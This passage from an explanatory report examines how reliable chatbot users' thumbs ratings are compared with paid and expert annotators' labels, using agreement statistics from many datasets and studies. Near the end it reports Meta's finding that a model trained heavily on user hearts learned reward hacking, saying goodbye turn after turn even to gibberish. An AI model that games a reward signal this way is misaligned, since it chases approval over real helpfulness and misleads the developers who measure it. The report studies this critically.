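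Agreement was lower at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers and crowdworkers there agreed about 63% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.26 on the same assumptions. The crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and chose between two responses at each step, so each pair got one label. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, and it vetted them by the quality of their writing instead of their labels. It excluded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

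Most of OpenAI's comparisons also had a single label, because more would have cost too much. We can use the earlier formula for repeated ratings to estimate how often a single label is wrong. If every pair has a correct answer and contractors make independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement implies that about 16% of labels are wrong. A majority vote of three contractors would reduce that to about 7%. But some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste, in which case neither contractor is wrong.

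### How filtering raises agreement

Reported figures are much higher for later datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest explanation, reporting agreement at each stage of preparing an Nvidia dataset. Three to five annotators from the contracting company Scale AI compared most pairs of responses, with no option to call a pair equal.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
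|---|---|
| All annotations | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest annotations per pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounded to a tie (22%) | 0.878 |

No annotator changed an answer between the first row and the last. The researchers removed the answers and pairs on which people disagreed.

Measuring agreement after discarding the outlying labels can be misleading. As an extreme case, suppose five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three of them always give the same answer, so keeping the three closest answers produces perfect agreement on every pair, although the labels contain no information.

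Filtering improves labels when annotators do better than chance. With a flip rate of 16%, a majority of five would be wrong about 3% of the time. The final label is therefore probably more reliable than the raw kappa of 0.489 suggests, but the filtered kappa doesn't show how reliable it is. To find out, a developer could have a second group of annotators independently label a sample of the same pairs, then compare the two groups' final labels.

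Filtering also leaves an easier set of pairs because it removes many cases on which people would disagree. Thumbs ratings include such cases, so comparing them with filtered labels can make thumbs ratings look worse than they are.

Real improvement is harder to separate from selection in Wang, Dong and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* (2024), an Nvidia dataset in which annotators scored each response on its own on a five-point scale. At least three people scored each response, and two more joined if the first three were far apart. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia and its vendor clarified the guidelines, had people review every annotation at least twice, kept the three closest scores and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Clearer guidelines probably made people more consistent, but keeping the closest scores and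 removing those annotators would raise agreement even if nobody had improved. Dropping responses with large remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. By the end, Nvidia and the vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

Even after this process, kappa for coherence was only 0.428. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so annotators had little variation to agree about.

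Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset described earlier, after similar filtering and with ties still included. More than 6,400 people worked on the dataset. Kappa was 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science and 0.857 for languages other than English. The multilingual figure may be lower because the labels were less spread out, which reduces weighted kappa even when annotators disagree no more. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor and chose "slightly better" more often, while Scale AI's annotators favoured stronger answers. A rough calculation from the spread of the final labels gives nearly the same average squared gap between annotators for the multilingual pairs (0.83) as for the general ones (0.87).

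*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses a set of rules or a language model to score the responses to a legal question, and a human annotator then checks which is better. The benchmark keeps a pair only if the annotator agrees with the automatic score, so the two agree on every remaining pair by design.

### Agreement among experts

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more often than contractors do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and financial spreadsheets. Three experts in the relevant occupation judged each model's output, comparing finished pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. They agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors in 2022. The tasks were much harder, though, and the best models' work was often close in quality to a professional's.

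Medicine has more detailed evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is an OpenAI test that uses a language model to check answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. The judgements come from a separate dataset for checking that grading, in which physicians decided for themselves whether an answer met a criterion, such as advising emergency care when needed. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the test for Japan. In law, three experts scored a random sample of exam answers for *LEXam* (2025), and two licensed lawyers scored answers from five models for *GreekBarBench* (2025). All the figures below include the items on which experts disagreed:

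| Source | What experts judged | Experts per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 2 to 5 | 77.5% of cases unanimous; kappa about 0.37 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 2 | 75.6%; kappa 0.51 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether a medical answer is correct | 10 | 84.1%; kappa 0.61 |
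| *LEXam* | Quality of a legal answer, from 0 to 10 | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| *GreekBarBench* | Facts, citations and analysis, from 1 to 10 | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.74 |

The HealthBench kappa is a rough estimate. Physicians judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, also corrects for chance.

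How well experts agree depends as much on what they are asked as on who they are. The German physicians agreed fairly well on whether an answer was correct, but poorly on how difficult a question was (alpha of 0.21). In *LEXam*, the experts' scores correlated at 0.70 but differed by about two points on average. The experts probably ranked the answers similarly but differed in strictness, which lowers kappa without lowering the correlation.

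Agreement is also different from accuracy. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy by having a model produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. When practising lawyers compared two documents, their choices matched the intended order 67% of the time. When lawyers scored the documents against detailed criteria, their scores matched it 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Detailed guidelines can evidently make expert labels worse if they leave out what experts notice. The intended order might be wrong in places, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience had reviewed the method.

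### Quality controls and their cost

Developers can screen, train and test annotators before they start. To join the GDPval project, professionals had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. During the work, developers can use the test questions and repeated items mentioned earlier, which they can't do with thumbs ratings.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes several checks on paid crowdworkers. The workers questioned chatbots and judged the answers while software recorded their mouse movements and tracked their eyes through a webcam. They also summarized each conversation. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below a threshold for how much they had looked at the responses. After reading the summaries, the researchers removed 24 workers, who had completed 9.4% of the tasks.

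Removing bad annotators helps less when most annotators are good. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to the case, so more selective hiring would probably not have removed it.

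Combining repeated labels can make curated preferences more reliable. In *JudgmentBench*, each task had 51 comparisons, or about 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were spread evenly. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that combining the actual comparisons produced a ranking close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. However, voting doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share, such as believing an invented citation.

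In adjudication, someone makes the final decision on disputed labels, so the result can depend on who that is. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians disagreed on a quarter of the items, and the figures imply that adjudication favoured one of them in about 58% of these disputes. A developer who sees only the final labels would not know about the disagreements.

These controls are expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the time spent on their 3,069 legal judgements at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. This is an estimate because much of the work was unpaid. They valued an hour at $1,000 for lawyers who came through partner firms and $125 for those who came through the data company Snorkel AI. Comparisons took less than half as long as scoring against criteria, so each comparison probably cost less than $11.

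Longer work costs far more to judge. In *GDPval*, each comparison took over an hour on average, and evaluating one model required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That comes to nearly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or about $250,000 at $125 an hour.

### The case against annotators as the standard

Annotators didn't write the prompts whose responses they judge, so even a unanimous label can be wrong for the user. Suppose a user wants a birthday poem for her father and gets two drafts, one lyrical and one that makes fun of his boat. Five annotators might all prefer the lyrical draft, but she knows that he would find it embarrassing.

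Ouyang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their contractors couldn't see where a customer would use a response, and the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases, so the labels partly reflected OpenAI's preferences. Most contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Better training can increase agreement by teaching annotators to apply the developer's rules, even if users care about something else. Yang and colleagues add that raters may agree because they all respond to a superficial feature of the text.

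Missing context also makes annotators less reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that when a HealthBench question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians would disagree were about 2.5 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. A user could often supply the missing information, but a physician reading a stored conversation can't ask for it. Still, missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

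Annotators agree especially poorly when they have to guess whether a user was satisfied. When OpenAI tested its satisfaction classifier, three in-house annotators judged 149 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.22), compared with the average pairwise kappa of 0.20 given earlier. Fleiss' kappa is lower than the pairwise average when annotators use the labels in different proportions, so some annotators probably labeled users as satisfied more often than others did.

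Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement on satisfaction (0.13), because annotators in the same validation exercise reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 on whether a message was related to work and 0.60 on whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. But they didn't see the model's responses, and annotators who compare two full responses have much more to go on. The 0.13 is therefore better evidence that satisfaction is hard to infer from a follow-up message than that curated preference labels in general are unreliable.

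Chang and colleagues provide a closer test, although they tested models instead of human annotators. Their crowdworkers chose a topic, asked their own questions and compared two responses. Two language models that read only the text predicted the workers' choices 53% and 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reward models trained on some of the choices and tested on the rest did no better, at about 55%. Adding mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64%. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used all of the data, including the test data, to pick the most useful signals. With all the signals included, accuracy was 61%.

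The choices were therefore not random, but they were almost impossible to predict from the text. A person's preference between two competent answers may depend on what they already know or how much they want to read. The workers were also comparing answers from strong models on topics they didn't know well, so many choices may have been close to arbitrary. Choices would probably be easier to predict if one response contained an obvious mistake.

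### Where users cannot judge the answer either

The main defence of curated labels is that asking a question doesn't qualify someone to judge the answer. The strength of this defence depends on the task.

Curated labels can be unreliable on factual questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though they wrote their own questions and had instructions to reward honest responses. They could have found the problem by clicking the links. Meta's hearts, as described earlier, also provided little information about accuracy. The crowdworkers were paid, so payment alone doesn't solve the problem. Someone has to check the facts, and a developer can pay people to do that.

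In *HelpSteer2*, the correlation between annotators' correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.94. This suggests that annotators weighed accuracy heavily when judging helpfulness, but it could also mean that they marked responses as correct because they liked them.

Physicians are better placed than most patients to judge whether a medical answer is correct, though a patient may be a better judge of whether the explanation was clear. The German panel's kappa of 0.61 suggests that physicians judge correctness with reasonable consistency. They are less consistent about how a model should handle a conversation. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 30% of cases about whether a model had sought enough context and in 19% about how it expressed uncertainty.

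Legal users face a similar problem, since a client may not discover a badly drafted clause until there is a dispute. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* judged the intended quality correctly only two-thirds of the time, so one lawyer's label is not very reliable. Combining several lawyers' comparisons is much more reliable, and few clients could provide an equivalent.

A user can run a script and see whether it does what they need, while an annotator with engineering experience can spot a security hole in the code that the user would miss. The kappa of 0.897 for code in HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't show whose judgement is better, because it comes from filtered labels and annotators were instructed to consider comments and coding style.

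Safety is the clearest case in which user approval can't be the standard. Someone who asks for help harassing a former partner may approve of the answer, and the person harmed doesn't get to rate it. But annotators also need context to judge safety. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They instead asked more specific questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or encouraged self-harm.

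The defence of curated labels is weak for poems, gifts and the tone of a message to a friend. An annotator can check that a poem for a user's father rhymes and mentions the right name, but only the user can say whether it suits him.

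## Comparing both labels on the same turns

The most direct way to test how informative thumbs ratings are is to pay annotators to judge responses that users have already rated. The turns with both kinds of label are called an overlap set. Most paid datasets, including Nvidia's, can't be used for this comparison because they contain new responses that no user rated.

### Building an overlap set

Suppose a developer separately samples 200 turns with a thumbs up, 200 with a thumbs down and 200 with no rating, as in the coding procedure described earlier. Including the unrated turns lets the developer check whether the responses users rate tend to be better or worse than average.

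The developer shuffles the three groups together and shows annotators each conversation up to and including the response. The annotators don't see the thumb, the user's reason or comment, or any later messages. An annotator who knows that a user disliked a recipe will look harder for something wrong with it, and a next message that begins "no, I said vegetarian" reveals the rating. At least two annotators independently mark each response good or bad, because with only one label the developer couldn't tell whether a disagreement with the thumb came from an unreliable user or an unreliable annotator.

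The false-up rate is the share of thumbs up on responses that annotators call bad, and the false-down rate is the share of thumbs down on responses they call good. "False" means only that the annotators disagreed with the user, who may have been right.

The developer should report both rates by topic. False ups are probably more common for medical answers, which users often can't check, than for scripts, which they can run. But 200 thumbs down give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and splitting them evenly among five topics raises it to about 15 points for each. The developer would do better to choose two or three important topics in advance and draw enough turns from each.

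### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose that 86% of the thumbs in a log are up, that annotators call 80% of the same responses good, and that the two agree on 75% of turns. That sounds respectable, but even if the thumbs had nothing to do with the annotators' labels, the two would agree on

0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.716,

or 71.6% of turns. Kappa is therefore

(0.75 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.12.

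If every user had pressed thumbs up without reading the response, agreement would have been 80%, higher than with the real ratings.

Three experts who checked a language model's annotations for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct.

Because thumbs up and thumbs down are sampled separately, the developer also has to weight each group by its share of the log to calculate agreement for the whole log. Otherwise, if thumbs down are 14% of ratings in the log but half of the sample, they count far too much.

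### How many thumbs equal one annotation

Under some strong assumptions, agreement rates can be used to calculate how many thumbs ratings carry as much information as one paid label. The assumptions are that every response is either good or bad, that half are good, that each kind of label has a fixed flip rate, e, which is the same for good and bad responses, and that the errors are independent.

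By the earlier formula for repeated ratings, two annotators agree at rate a = (1 − e)² + e². Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

The same steps for a thumb and an annotator, who agree at rate c, give

2c − 1 = (1 − 2e_thumb)(1 − 2e_annotator).

Labeling errors shrink every difference the developer wants to measure to 1 − 2e of its true size. If the true share of good responses rises by one point, the share of positive labels rises by only 1 − 2e points. Detecting this smaller change takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as error-free labels would, so each label gives (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free one.

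If a = 0.75 and c = 0.65 (invented values), then (1 − 2e)² for annotators is 0.50, so 1 − 2e is 0.707 and the flip rate is about 15%. For thumbs, 1 − 2e is 0.30 / 0.707, or 0.424, so the flip rate is about 29%. An annotation is therefore worth 0.50 of a clean label and a thumbs rating is worth 0.424², or 0.18, so about 2.8 thumbs ratings equal one annotation.

The exchange rate simplifies to ((2a − 1) / (2c − 1))², which is very sensitive to c. An overlap set of 400 rated turns would measure c to within about five percentage points. If the estimate were 0.65, one annotation could be as informative as 1.6 thumbs ratings (at c = 0.70) or 6.3 (at c = 0.60).

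### When the exchange rate fails

The assumption that errors are independent is the hardest to defend. If 10% of responses contain a plausible mistake that nobody notices, two otherwise perfect annotators will agree every time, and the formula will give them a flip rate of zero even though they are wrong about 10% of responses. Users who miss the same mistakes will also look more accurate than they are.

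Users and annotators may also be judging different things. If users report their satisfaction perfectly, but it matches the annotators' idea of quality only 70% of the time, the formula counts the mismatch as user error. Some evidence suggests that such mismatches are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' written complaints about chatbot responses and used a language model to classify each complaint by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model put only 47.9% in that category. The rest were complaints of the kind a user might make after asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan. An annotator who sees only the original request would have no reason to mark that recipe down.

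*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) made a less direct comparison, between the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts and the emotions outside readers saw there. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both human readers and language models.

Error rates may also differ between good and bad responses, or between topics. A single flip rate then describes neither group accurately, and the developer should use the false-up and false-down rates instead. The formula can also mislead when one class is much more common than the other. The experts mentioned above agreed 92.6% of the time, so the formula would value each of their labels at 0.85 of a clean one, even though their kappa suggests they seldom flagged the same items as wrong.

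The formula doesn't account for selection bias, because it covers only errors in the ratings users gave. In the earlier example of a log that overstated quality, users never pressed the wrong thumb, so the formula would count its 990 ratings as equivalent to 990 clean labels, although they were only about as informative as ten for estimating the share of good responses.

### Why thumbs rarely yield a pair

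The exchange rate also doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons, because thumbs almost never provide them. Users can sometimes regenerate a response, which produces two responses to the same prompt. But if users rate 0.1% of responses, and rate each one independently, both will have a thumb in one case out of a million. With 86% of ratings being thumbs up, about a quarter of those cases would have one thumb up and one thumb down, so a hundred million regenerated responses would yield about 24 usable pairs. The real number may be higher, since someone who dislikes the first response and loves the second may be unusually likely to rate both.

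A developer can instead generate the missing half of the pair. For *WildFeedback*, Shi and colleagues took responses that users had complained about and had GPT-4 summarize what each user seemed to want, then write a new response to fit that summary. They used the new response as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. In other versions of the dataset, a smaller model wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without it.

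The weakness of this approach is that the user never sees the new response. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a sample, and it found that more than 70% of its own new responses fitted the user's summarized preferences better than the originals. In the smaller models' pairs, the response written with the summary was the better fit only about half the time. Even the 70% figure is uncertain, because GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on such comparisons only 57% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. A thumbs down alone would be harder to use this way, since it gives the model nothing to summarize.

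### What crowdworkers made of BlenderBot's thumbs

Researchers have published very little that compares thumbs with paid labels on the same responses. The only large overlap set appears to be the one that Xu and colleagues built from conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged each message good or bad, and the majority decided. Users who pressed thumbs down had also chosen a reason:

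| User's feedback | Messages labelled | Crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% |

The false-up rate was 10.3%. Weighting the four reasons by how often users chose them gives a false-down rate of about 49%, so crowdworkers saw nothing seriously wrong with almost half of the messages that users disliked.

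Even so, thumbs down were more useful than thumbs up. A thumbs down raised the chance that crowdworkers would call a message bad from 17.5% to 51%, while a thumbs up lowered it only to 10.3%. Crowdworkers agreed most often with the complaint that a reply was off topic, perhaps because anyone reading the conversation can see that. A thumbs down with the reason "Other" was only weak evidence of a fault.

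The figures imply that thumbs ratings matched crowdworkers' labels on about 70% of all rated messages, with a kappa of 0.40. If a product had ChatGPT's 86% thumbs-up share and its users had the same false-up and false-down rates, raw agreement would be 84%, but kappa would still be about 0.39.

The errors were far from symmetric. Users gave a thumbs down to about 37% of the rated messages that crowdworkers called good, but a thumbs up to only 16% of those that crowdworkers called bad. The single flip rate in the exchange-rate formula would therefore describe these users poorly.

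BlenderBot's data can also be used to separate selection from disagreement. About 48% of users' thumbs were up. Crowdworkers called about 68% of the rated messages good, and 82.5% of the unrated ones. So roughly 14 points of the gap between 48% and 82.5% arise because users tended to rate worse messages, and the other 20 because users judged the same messages more harshly than the crowdworkers did.

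These results may not apply to current products. BlenderBot 3 often wrote replies that were nonsensical or ignored what the user had just said, and such faults are easier for an outsider to spot than a subtle error in a long answer. Many of its users were also trying to provoke it. In those adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated 80.9% of the liked messages as good, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

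### Checking votes on an AI reviewer

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a more recent study, looked only at negative votes. They came from a public website where a language model comments on research papers and users can like or dislike each comment. Of 27,587 comments, 407 received a like and 283 a dislike. The researchers had another language model sort the disliked comments by probable reason and checked a sample by hand.

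The model classified 38.5% of the disliked comments as raising problems that didn't exist, 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed, and 17.3% as valid but trivial. The false-down rate is 22% if trivial comments count as bad and 40% if they count as good, so the result can depend as much on the annotators' guidelines as on the users. Many users were presumably reading criticism of their own papers, so they probably had a stake in the outcome. The study didn't sort the liked comments, so it provides no false-up rate.

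### Experts and Chatbot Arena votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena closely resemble thumbs ratings. On this public website, visitors write a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Like users who give thumbs ratings, they are unpaid, judge responses to their own prompts and have no guidelines. But they compare two responses instead of rating one, and many visit specifically to test models.

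*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked its votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which response. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and the paper concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

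However, everyone usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo, so chance agreement was also high. The chance and kappa figures here are rough calculations from the published win rates, ignoring ties:

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
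| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

With only 160 comparisons in each row, these kappas could easily be off by 0.25. They support the votes much less strongly than the raw percentages suggest, though they don't show that the visitors voted at random. Agreement among the experts was also unimpressive for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap between visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

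Surge AI takes a much harsher view. It reports disagreeing with 52% of 500 votes from the same website and gives examples in which visitors preferred a confident false answer. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how it counted ties, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells annotation. If every vote had picked one of two responses, 48% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. The examples show that visitors make such mistakes, but the 52% isn't a usable error rate.

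### Microsoft's work on predicting thumbs

Microsoft has published some of the most detailed research on thumbs ratings in a modern chatbot, but it assumes the ratings are correct instead of testing them. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, a method for predicting whether a Bing Copilot user gave a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

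SPUR first has GPT-4 read a few hundred conversations with their thumbs ratings and list up to three ways each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. GPT-4 then condenses these lists into ten signs of satisfaction, such as thanking the model, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as repeating a question. Finally, it scores new conversations from 0 to 10 on each sign. The prediction is the total satisfaction score minus the total dissatisfaction score.

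Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on about 40,000 conversations using weighted F1, a 0-to-100 score that combines the share of a method's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. SPUR scored 75.4, and a simple statistical model trained on the same few hundred conversations scored 73.3, so SPUR's main advantage is that its predictions are easier to explain.

The results also imply that about 70% of the conversations had a thumbs up. Always predicting a thumbs up would then be right about 70% of the time, compared with 77% for SPUR, and would score about 58. The 70% estimate also implies that SPUR's kappa was about 0.4 and that it found fewer than half of the thumbs down. All 20 signs had a statistically significant association with the thumbs, but even a weak one would be significant with so many conversations.

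Methods that focused on response quality did worse. When GPT-4 predicted satisfaction from a fixed list of response-quality features, it scored 57.7, no better than always predicting a thumbs up. An existing reward model scored 52.7. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because such models learn from judgements by people who weren't in the conversation. Another possible reason is that reward models mostly learn to compare responses to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable between a conversation about tax and one about poetry.

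SPUR therefore shows that Copilot's thumbs are related to what users write, which would be unlikely if most thumbs were careless clicks. It doesn't show how often users approved of bad responses, because no annotators judged the responses independently. SPUR also predicts one label for a whole conversation, and *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that it did relatively poorly at judging satisfaction with single messages.

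Ratings of single turns generally seem hard to predict. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 responses that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. Scores from general-purpose language-model judges correlated only weakly with the users' ratings (0.13 to 0.21). A method that reused the same user's earlier ratings reached 0.33, and a judge with a summary of the user's history reached 0.36. Ratings may therefore depend heavily on the user's own standards, which an annotator who sees a single conversation can't know.

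For the same reason, a developer should be cautious about using a language model as the annotator in an overlap set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good responses and had a model repair each one twice, with and without feedback describing the error. When only the repair made with feedback had worked, a strong language model preferred the correct response 81% of the time if a small model had made the repairs, but only 55% of the time if a larger model had. With real complaints instead of planted errors, the figures were 54% and 34%, though the test of whether a repair had worked was unreliable there (its kappa with human annotators was 0.24). If a user presses thumbs down and a language model finds nothing wrong, the model may have missed the fault.

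### Spending a label budget

A developer who can afford 1,000 paid labels has two different uses for them: finding faults and measuring how common they are.

Thumbs-down turns are the best place to look for faults. At BlenderBot's rates, labeling 300 thumbs-down turns would uncover about 154 bad responses, compared with about 53 from 300 unrated turns. Written comments reduce the effort further. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports that its tool for answering questions about scientific papers received 2,433 thumbs in nine weeks, 85% of them up. The paper sorts 383 neutral or negative comments into five kinds of complaint. The most common was a request for more detail, followed by incorrect or missing references. Those two complaints need different fixes, and a count of thumbs down wouldn't have separated them.

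But thumbs down reveal only the faults that users notice and bother to report. At the rates in Xu and colleagues' data, 6% of the BlenderBot messages that crowdworkers would have called bad had a thumbs down, and nearly all the others had no rating. On topics where users can't judge accuracy, such as medicine or law, it is worth having experts check some thumbs-up turns as well.

Measuring quality requires labels on a random sample of all turns. Thumbs can still help, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The developer trains a model on the thumbs log to predict whether each response is good, runs it on every turn, and uses the random labels to correct it:

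estimate = labelled average + λ × (average prediction for all turns − average prediction for labelled turns)

Suppose annotators call 73% of the random sample good. The model predicts 85% for those turns and 84% for all turns. Both predictions are clearly too high, but the difference between them suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better responses than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 73 + (84 − 85), or 72%. The bias in the thumbs cancels because it affects both predictions equally, but any bias in the annotators' labels remains.

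The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much the predictions count, and the developer can estimate its best value from the labelled turns. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the labels, the best λ reduces the number of labels needed by up to r². That is a saving of up to 36% when r = 0.6 and 9% when r = 0.3, no matter how many thumbs went into the model. The exchange rate, by which a million thumbs could equal 360,000 annotations, gives thumbs a much higher value because it assumes the developer already knows how they err. Here the developer has to learn that from the paid labels.

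One reasonable split of the 1,000 labels would be 500 for random turns, 300 for thumbs-down turns, 100 for thumbs-up turns and 100 for second opinions. If about 80% of responses are good, the random turns would measure that share to within 3.5 percentage points. The thumbs-up turns would show roughly how many thumbs-ups are false, and the second opinions would show how far to trust the annotators. A team that mainly wants to fix its product could move labels from random turns to thumbs-down turns, but it would need to keep the two groups separate when reporting quality. At BlenderBot's rates, pooling the 500 random and 300 thumbs-down turns would make it look as if 70% of responses were good instead of 82%.

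## What each kind of label teaches a model

Agreement rates count every labeling error equally, but some errors do much more damage than others when a developer trains a model on the labels. Careless clicks mostly add noise, but if users consistently reward a trait other than quality, training makes that trait more common in the model's responses.

Suppose 1% of a chat model's responses contain a warm goodbye, and the reward model always scores those responses highest. A common training method has the model write four responses to each prompt and then trains it on the highest-scoring one. At least one of the four will contain a goodbye 3.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). If the model learns to say goodbye that often, a second round raises the share to 15% and a third to 47%. Annotators checking the original log would hardly have noticed the problem, since it affected one response in a hundred.

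Labels that match expert judgement 90% of the time can train a worse model than labels that match it 80% of the time. A developer has to train a model on the labels and see how it behaves to find out what they teach.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues did this with users' hearts, using three reward models. The two described earlier are the heart model, trained on a million responses with and without hearts, and the helpfulness model, trained on experts' pairwise comparisons. The third, a safety model, was trained on experts' labels for responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

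Meta trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter chat model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then compared the three versions in the A/B test described earlier.

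| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

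Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.07 means that experts would prefer the baseline's response to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means they would prefer it to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. These rates are a reward model's predictions, and the published results include no human ratings of the three versions' helpfulness.

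The loss also doesn't prove that hearts reward unhelpful responses. It may have happened because hearts had 0.3 of a total weight of 1.3 in the aggressive version, which left less of the training for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they found that the heart and helpfulness scores generally rose together. A fourth version with an unrelated reward at the same weight would have shown how much of the loss came from hearts in particular.

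The farewells are a clearer side effect. Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking (raising the score without the improvement it is supposed to measure) only in the aggressive version, which said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. But most of the increase in "bye" already appeared in the moderate version. In one of the paper's examples, it answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

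### Predicting hearts and measuring quality

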